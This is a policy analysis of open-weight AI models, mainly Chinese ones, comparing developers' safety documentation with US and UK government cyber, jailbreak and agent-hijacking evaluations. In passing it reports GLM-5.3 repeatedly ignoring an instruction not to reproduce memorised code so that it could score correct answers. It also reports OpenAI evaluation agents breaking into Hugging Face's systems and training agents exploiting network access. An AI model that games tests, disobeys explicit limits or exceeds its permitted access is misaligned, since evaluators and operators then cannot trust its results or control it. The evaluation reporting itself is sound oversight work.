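A stronger model gives its developer more to test, which may be why Moonshot ran cyber tests on K3 and Meta ran none on the much smaller Glimmer. But capability doesn't explain why OpenAI and DeepSeek tested differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in OpenAI's tests of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. Yet DeepSeek's safety report on R1, published a month after gpt-oss, has no biological tests.

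A developer also has to run some tests to learn how capable its model is in a dangerous field. General benchmarks give a hint, as R1's jump in chemistry scores did, but a company that never follows up can go on believing that its model is too weak to need testing. Capability can therefore explain why a careful developer tests one model more than another, but it doesn't explain well why a developer runs no tests at all.

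Some companies sell access to their best model and give away a weaker one. Selling the best model might lead a company to hire safety testers and write a safety framework, and it could then apply both to its open models. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of leading companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, offers some support for this. By July 2025, OpenAI had published figures from its biology tests, with human scores for comparison. Meta mentioned tests covering chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons but gave no details or figures, and DeepSeek apparently reported no tests.

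At the time, Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Google kept theirs closed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). This fits the idea that companies that keep their best models closed document more. Nationality can't explain the difference, because Meta is American. But the tests that OpenAI and Google had published by then were of closed models, so they don't show that either company would take the same care with an open one.

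OpenAI did take that care a month later, with gpt-oss. Google has a closed flagship, Gemini, but that did not guarantee fuller documentation of its open model. The passage on safer training data for Gemma 3 was the shortest of the five American ones, and Casper and colleagues found no test of a modified copy of the model. A closed flagship can also give a company a reason to do less. Meta, for example, left Glimmer outside its safety framework because the closed Muse Spark was stronger.

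In its July comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open models of DeepSeek, Google or Meta. It added gpt-oss in an update that November and found none there either.

A model's developer predicts its documentation better than any of the other explanations do. Chae and colleagues used software to compare the wording of the 500 cards and found that the cards from several major developers formed distinct groups. Casper and colleagues' results point the same way. Alibaba wrote one to three sentences about safer training data for each of Qwen3, which produces text, and Wan, which produces video.

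Some of this is trivial, because a company that writes one model card will often copy it for the next. It also doesn't explain why a company adopted its habits. Nationality may well have played a part, through the customers a company wants, its regulators and its rivals. But two developers from the same country can make very different choices. OpenAI and Meta are both rich American companies with closed flagships, yet OpenAI tested its own open model by attacking it and published the results, while Meta described no such test of Glimmer.

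## What did outside testers find that Chinese developers had not reported?

Outside testers can fill some of the gaps in a developer's documentation, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. Governments have done much of this work on Chinese models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published five assessments of them, the last together with UK AISI. CAISI measured how well the models could hack and, for some, how easily people could jailbreak or hijack them, often where the developer had published nothing on the subject. None of the five describes an attempt to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

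### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI began with three DeepSeek models: R1, its revision R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek had disclosed much the same weakness that month in its own safety report on R1. CAISI's new finding was that the weakness remained in the revised version.

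The results on agent hijacking, the same kind of attack as prompt injection, were new. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in none. DeepSeek's report covered only what R1 would write in answer to a question, so a company planning to give the model access to its email could not have learned about the hijacking risk from DeepSeek.

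CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. A Chinese developer is unlikely to report this as a defect, because its regulator expects the model to uphold core socialist values.

Some of CAISI's other comparisons were weaker. It announced that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but Cybernews pointed out that this came from comparing V3.1 with GPT-5-mini alone. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, a newsletter on open models, Lambert and Brand (2025) noted that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on three knowledge benchmarks were close to the company's own, but that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were far from accepted results. CAISI has since acknowledged that it tends to score models lower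 on that benchmark than other testers do, which it attributes to different prompts, tools and computing budgets.

The announcement also gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the comparison that people could download and run without a company's filters.

### Two reports on capability

CAISI's next two assessments included much less about safety. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. It tested the model's abilities in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and how closely its answers followed the party line. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI reported no tests of refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking.

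The hacking results are still useful because CAISI compared them with those of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. K2 Thinking scored higher on one benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5 per cent against 42.2), and lower on the other, Cybench (40.0 against 49.5). GPT-5 did much better than either model. On this evidence, K2 Thinking gave would-be hackers little that they could not already get from an American open model.

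CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. On difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32 per cent from a sample of the tasks, the same as the small GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

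Here outside testing showed that a developer had made its model look stronger than it was. Developers have a commercial reason to advertise ability in coding and mathematics but not to measure how much a model would help a criminal, so the subjects they leave out are more likely to concern safety. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it did not supply the missing safety information.

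### GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the broadest of the five, with sections on hacking, agent hijacking and safeguards. CAISI notes in each that Z.ai had reported no results of its own. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

CAISI measured hacking ability with two benchmarks. ExploitBench gives the model known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges.

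| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, roughly equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI used different tests and found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 narrow hacking tasks, according to Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on these results. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

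GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, it refused none of them. A developer that published only the refusal rate on the questions would have given a misleading impression of the model's safeguards, even though the figure was accurate.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2's refusals in biology are weak, but not whether its answers would be useful.

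GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, though not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai could have advertised this result if it had run the test and published it, so a gap in a developer's documentation doesn't always conceal bad news.

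CAISI calls its safeguards results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not test a copy with its refusals removed. It tested the American models with their makers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with none, to match what users of each would encounter. That is a sensible basis for choosing between products, but all the American models in that part of the assessment were closed, so the comparison doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak because Z.ai is Chinese or because the model is open.

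### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. It is the only one of the five assessments that came out before the public could download the model.

K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 put its score at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, and the joint assessment does not explain the change, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

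The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, and each model had ten attempts.

| | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks (of 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable closed American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

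The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had a deliberate route through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave K3 its initial access. From the one complete attack, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone directed it to and gave it access.

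K3's safeguards did not hold. They did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests.

The testers found K3 "significantly below" the best American models after switching off the system safeguards on the closed American models, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. That is the right way to compare capability. But a criminal who opens an account with an American company gets the version with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not get in the way. K3's disadvantage as a tool for that criminal is therefore smaller than the gap between steps 17 and 28.5.

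Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone. They did not test biology or resistance to hijacking. According to Clark, UK AISI said that once K3's weights were public, it would run the same tests it had used on other open models.

The joint assessment compared K3 with closed models, which Moonshot's own cyber evaluation had not done. It also strengthens K3's record on outside review, because two government institutes tested the model before its release became irreversible. It isn't clear whether Moonshot invited them or considered their results when it went ahead with the release.

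### GLM-5.3 and the private testers

Z.ai published more about its next model. In the card for *GLM-5.3*, the company says that the model's cyber capability developed faster than it expected and that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai released the model in stages in August 2026 and delayed the weights by two weeks to work on its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

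Later tests suggest that the controls were still not very strong. Anthropic said in September that relatively simple techniques could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, close to the 14 per cent for Anthropic's own Mythos, which the company restricts for fear of misuse. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. But NIST also described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

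The security company Irregular ran 13 simulated attacks with the released version of GLM-5.3. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times notes that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical.

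Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had often already seen the open-source code in which it was asked to find planted flaws. Its memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. When the testers told it not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Any developer's cyber scores can therefore overstate a model's ability to find flaws if the model remembers the original code. The tests also showed that GLM-5.3 will sometimes ignore an explicit restriction, which matters to companies that want to use it as an agent.

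### Can these reports replace the developer's own?

The five government assessments cover some subjects much better than others.

| Assessment | Hacking ability | Refusals or jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Biology | Party line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
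| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusals only | No |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Yes | Cyber only | No | No | No |

CAISI tested how closely two groups of models followed the party line, but it described no test in any of the five of whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The general science benchmarks it often used don't measure this. The most useful public figures on Chinese models and biology come from American competitors, in comparisons that OpenAI made for gpt-oss and Meta made for Muse Glimmer.

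Timing limits these reports as well. CAISI published its assessment of R1 eight months after the weights came out, its assessment of K2 Thinking five weeks after, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after, all too late to affect the release. Its assessment of K3 appeared after Moonshot had promised a date for the weights, which left four days for anyone to object.

Outsiders also see only the finished model. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, though their technical papers describe agents that exploited network access during training and in some cases crashed internal systems. Outside testers could not have discovered these incidents by downloading the weights, and they cannot explain why a developer thought the risks of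 a release were acceptable. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state vulnerability databases.

The American government has an obvious interest in the results. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates".

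CAISI's published results are more balanced than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, in contrast to its conclusion about V3.1 the year before. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached nearly the same estimate of its hacking ability as CAISI. CAISI also describes its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them, as Lambert and Brand did. There is little sign that it distorted individual results.

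The choice of models to assess is a more serious source of bias. CAISI appears to have published no comparable report on an American open-weight model. The evaluations in NIST's news listings from the summer of 2026 are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The closest CAISI has come is its assessment of K2 Thinking, which includes capability scores for gpt-oss but does not cover gpt-oss's safeguards. CAISI also helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models, and reported that at least one attack had succeeded against every model. But that study examined a shared weakness rather than assessing any one company's model.

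The safeguards tests included no American open models, so readers can easily mistake a problem with open weights for a problem with China. NVIDIA's Nemotron, for example, was highly vulnerable to hijacking in Gray Swan's tests. CAISI could run the same tests it ran on GLM-5.2 with Nemotron, Gemma 3 or Muse Spark Open, whose weights are also free to download.

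## Do American developers point to Chinese models to justify a release?

OpenAI pointed to Chinese models when it published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta did so less prominently with Muse Glimmer a year later. Both companies relied on how well Chinese models already perform on dangerous tasks, not on how little safety documentation the Chinese developers had published. OpenAI also has a written rule that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. That rule could eventually matter more than either release because it applies to models that OpenAI itself would consider dangerous.

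### The Chinese models OpenAI chose

OpenAI can do almost nothing about a model once people have downloaded it, so Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to "differential harm" than in earlier OpenAI releases. The term means how much a model adds to what malicious people can already do with existing technology. They measured it against three Chinese models that they regarded as the leading open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

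OpenAI ran biology tests on the Chinese models and on a copy of gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to be dangerous. SecureBio, an outside specialist, ran four more tests.

| Biology test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Published protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions | Within the margin of error of all three Chinese models |
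| Unpublished protocols | Significantly better than the Chinese models |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web browsing |

The version OpenAI released had a smaller advantage. Without web browsing, it performed about as well as at least one existing open model on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with the open models already available.

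That conclusion fits most of the table, but not the row on unpublished protocols, where both the fine-tuned copy and the original did significantly better than the Chinese models. On this test, the release did improve on what anyone could already download. OpenAI's better defence is that gpt-oss still fell short of a strong human expert, a comparison that doesn't depend on Chinese models. Elsewhere in the paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

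The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI tested the Chinese models without the malicious fine-tuning it had given its own. It did make some allowance for extra tools. SecureBio's tests included R1-0528 with web browsing, and OpenAI also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. A Chinese model given both the fine-tuning and the tools would probably have scored higher, so the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible.

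However, test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip, while R1 needs a rack of expensive hardware, so an attacker with one chip gains a good deal from gpt-oss-120b even if it only matches R1's scores.

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own closed model o3, not with any Chinese model. The claim that gpt-oss added little cyber risk therefore rested on its poor performance, since none of the models could complete a simulated attack. Four months later, CAISI supplied part of the missing comparison when it found gpt-oss ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking on one hacking benchmark and behind it on another.

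All of these figures are a baseline of what Chinese models can do. OpenAI had to produce them itself because DeepSeek had not yet published its safety report on R1, and that report would contain no biology tests anyway. A company that regarded Chinese documentation as sufficient could have skipped this work.

### Meta, Google and NVIDIA

Meta used a shorter version of the same argument for Muse Glimmer, which it compared with Kimi K3 and with two models of similar size. The comparison with K3 is less useful because Glimmer runs on a powerful home computer, while K3 needs many specialised chips, so many of the people who could misuse Glimmer could not run K3. Google's Gemma 4 is a better baseline because it is about the same size as Glimmer and has more knowledge of virology. Meta's argument would therefore hold without any Chinese model.

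According to Wallace and colleagues, Google's and Meta's 2024 papers on Gemma and Llama 3 estimated harm from how often a model refuses unsafe requests. This is not a marginal-risk argument, because it involves no comparison with what attackers already have. It is unclear whether Google has since compared Gemma's dangerous capabilities with those of Chinese models.

NVIDIA publicly defends open models by comparing them with closed ones. In July 2026 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). NVIDIA accepted that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards, but said these risks are not unique to open systems. This argument defends open models in general, so it would apply to a Nemotron model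 regardless of how thoroughly NVIDIA had tested it.

### The argument step by step

The marginal-risk argument that OpenAI made for gpt-oss can be set out in five steps.

1. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should ask how the release would change what attackers can do.
2. An attacker can already download the best existing open model. Call its score on a dangerous task B.
3. The developer modifies its new model as an attacker would and measures the result. Call that score N.
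4. The release gives the attacker N − B extra points, or nothing if N is no higher than B.
5. If the gain is smaller than some tolerance, the release adds little risk, and the benefits of openness can justify it.

The argument has merit. If an attacker would have done the same thing with a model already on Hugging Face, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. A developer making this argument also has to measure its model, which a general appeal to openness does not require.

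In steps 2 and 3, a developer can make its release look safer by choosing a strong baseline that few attackers could run, or by testing its own model half-heartedly. Step 5 requires a cutoff, but OpenAI never said how many extra points it would have considered too many. It said only that gpt-oss did not "substantially" advance what open models could do in biology.

Chinese developers can make the argument as easily as American ones. The Zhipu engineer made a similar one in saying that open releases change little because the United States already has better models. That baseline is weaker, though, because an attacker can't download most of those American models.

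### Small steps add up

The trouble comes after step 5. Once the developer publishes the model, N becomes the new B, and the next developer starts from there.

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of virology troubleshooting, and every developer treats a gain of up to 3 points as insignificant. An American company releases a model that scores 43, a Chinese company follows with one that scores 46, and three more releases score 49, 52 and 55. Each developer can truthfully say that its model barely improved on what was available, yet together they have raised the score by 15 points. If biologists had judged that a model scoring 50 could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, the fourth release would have crossed that line with the same 3-point gain as the others.

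Critics of marginal-risk reasoning call it a ratchet, because the baseline can move up but never down. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their own tests have a margin of error several points wide, so a 3-point gain could look like no gain. The baseline can also move quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so it had no results for two of the three models OpenAI was using for comparison.

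Wallace and colleagues themselves say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach a dangerous level of risk without any one release adding much. They also expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold.

The best reply is to combine the marginal test with a fixed limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biology. A model counts as High if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because the comparison is with 2021, nobody can lower a model's rating by pointing to a recent Chinese model. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 50 would stop the fourth release but not the first three. However, outsiders can't be sure that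 OpenAI's limit is firm, because the company has not published its full criteria for High.

Another reply is that one company's restraint achieves little. If a Chinese developer is about to release a model that scores 43, an American company that holds back its own 43 only delays the release of such a model by a few weeks. This is a serious point, but it wrongly assumes that releases are independent. Developers learn from published models and train on their outputs, which was Zvi Mowshowitz's main worry about gpt-oss, so holding back might also slow the next release. The delay itself may also be valuable if defenders use the time.

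Defenders also benefit from each release, and gradual increases in capability give them more time to adapt than a sudden jump would. This argument is more convincing for hacking, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it, than for biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than writing harmful instructions.

A stricter solution would limit the total gain across all developers, for example to 3 points a year. Someone with authority over companies in both countries would have to keep count.

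### Rules that loosen when a rival's are loose

A fixed limit stops the ratchet only if it stays fixed. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High. But the framework has an exception for cases where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, on three conditions:

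- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

OpenAI summarised the exception in its April 2025 announcement of the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the opening sentence, in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements". On its own the sentence sounds like open-ended permission, but the announcement lists the conditions immediately afterwards.

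The conditions are sensible, but they would not constrain OpenAI much if the rival's model were open-weight. Nobody can monitor or ban the users of a downloaded model, so almost any service that OpenAI runs itself would be "more protective". The condition on overall risk is itself a marginal-risk test. Once a rival's dangerous model is public, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. The condition was supposed to stop developers from lowering their safeguards in response to one another, but it could fail as soon as another developer crossed the limit.

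The third condition would be harder to meet if OpenAI published the weights of a High model. Attackers could remove its refusals about as easily as those of the rival's model, so OpenAI would struggle to claim that its own was better protected. On a strict reading, the exception covers looser safeguards on closed products but not the open release of a dangerous model, though the framework does not state this explicitly.

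A rival's documentation could indirectly affect OpenAI's decision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, the group considers other developers' deployments of models that have crossed a threshold, along with "any public evidence of the safeguards applied". If a Chinese developer publishes nothing about its safeguards, the group might conclude that there are none, and that the world is already risky enough for OpenAI's own safeguards to matter less. The exception's requirement for rigorous confirmation should prevent OpenAI from treating missing documentation as proof that there are no safeguards. OpenAI could also download the model and test it.

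This exception is the clearest way thin Chinese documentation could lower an American standard, but it would lower safeguards rather than documentation. The framework would still commit OpenAI to publishing the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for deploying major models.

It is debatable whether any Chinese model has already met the condition for using the exception. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks, which falls short of that. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. K3 comes closer to this, since it found previously unknown flaws and wrote some working exploits in Moonshot's own tests.

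OpenAI's decisions in 2026 went in the opposite direction from the exception. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two developments, both involving its own models, had underscored the growing risks. Agents in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements that slow its releases and said the company had held back another model,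 GPT-6.1 Astra. The rewritten framework could keep the exception, narrow it or drop it.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Its section on accepting risk makes no allowance for what rivals do. This matters because California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars for violating its own published framework, although what counts as a violation under the law is unclear.

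Companies other than OpenAI also take their rivals into account. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. They found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. If every company lets its standards drop to just above those of the least careful one, a single careless developer can lower standards at all the others.

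That finding doesn't show that Google or Meta has an exception like OpenAI's. OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools. But that rule determines which dangers a company tracks, and doesn't let the company relax safeguards because a competitor has none. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score of the twelve, 34 per cent, but they were judging its policy before the February 2026 revision.

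### The July letter

The companies' most prominent public statement about open weights came in a letter on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3 prompted the letter, and the Trump administration had been considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation.

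The number of signatories grew from 25 on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026) to 77 three days later (PPC Land). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, lists more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM all signed. Their safety documentation ranges from OpenAI's worst-case tests to the few sentences that Google wrote about Gemma 3's training data. The signatories made no commitment to test their models or publish the results.

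They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see. In a recent example, Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, but commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself, Axios reported.

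The signatories asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, to fund shared data and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If this means rules should wait until somebody has suffered harm, it is a weak standard for model weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A dangerous-capability test is useful because it can warn of harm before it occurs. But the phrase could mean only that rules should rest on evidence, which few people would dispute.

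A Chinese model prompted the letter, but the signatories never mention China. The closest they come is warning that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which is an argument about competitiveness, not about how much a developer should publish.

Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed ones. OpenAI fits the pattern less well, because it signed even though it also sells mainly closed models.

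### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, was more moderate than some of his critics had expected. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

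Amodei instead proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He wanted the test results to settle whether an open model is too dangerous, and thought the signatories had assumed the answer. His main example was biology. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

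The proposal doesn't specify what test result should block a release. If regulators compared each model with those already available, the ratchet would continue with regulators overseeing it. If they set an absolute limit, an American company might be unable to release a model no more dangerous than a Chinese one people had already downloaded, and would have good reason to complain. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its own interest. Without China's cooperation, American companies would face the kind of imbalance OpenAI's exception was written to address.

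A mandatory test could also leave the public no better informed if it only produced a confidential file for officials, much as China's filing system does.

### What companies say about Chinese documentation

Neither Amodei nor the signatories of the letter mention how much Chinese developers publish. In July, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the dangers of powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told the site she believed the companies were genuinely concerned about safety but also anxious about cheaper competitors.

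OpenAI has therefore cited Chinese open models both to justify releasing its own and to warn officials about their dangers. These positions are compatible, because the Chinese models of 2026 are much more capable than those OpenAI tested in 2025. But if Chinese models are now dangerous, the argument that a new American release adds little beyond what they can already do is much less reassuring than it was for gpt-oss.

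OpenAI has come closest to citing other developers' lack of openness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, around the start of December, the company said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In InfoCom's account, OpenAI did not single out Chinese laboratories, but used this uncertainty to argue for common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. It proposed requiring companies to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, but left open how anyone would enforce this.

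If Chinese models set the floor for documentation, American companies would make the opposite demand, that they should have to show less because their rivals show little. None of these companies has made that argument in public. Doing so would draw attention to a company's own thin documentation, so companies have more reason to make the argument in private meetings with officials, or to act on it without saying anything.

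## Do American policymakers cite thin Chinese documentation as a reason to ask for less?

No American official or legislator seems to have argued in public that developers may publish less about safety because Chinese developers publish little. The argument does not appear in the open-model section of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, in the commerce secretary's comments on DeepSeek, in the letters and November 2026 report from two House committees, or in press accounts of the 2026 dispute over Kimi K3. Officials often criticise Chinese models, but mostly to promote American ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, came closest when he used K3 to argue against requiring federal approval before models are released.

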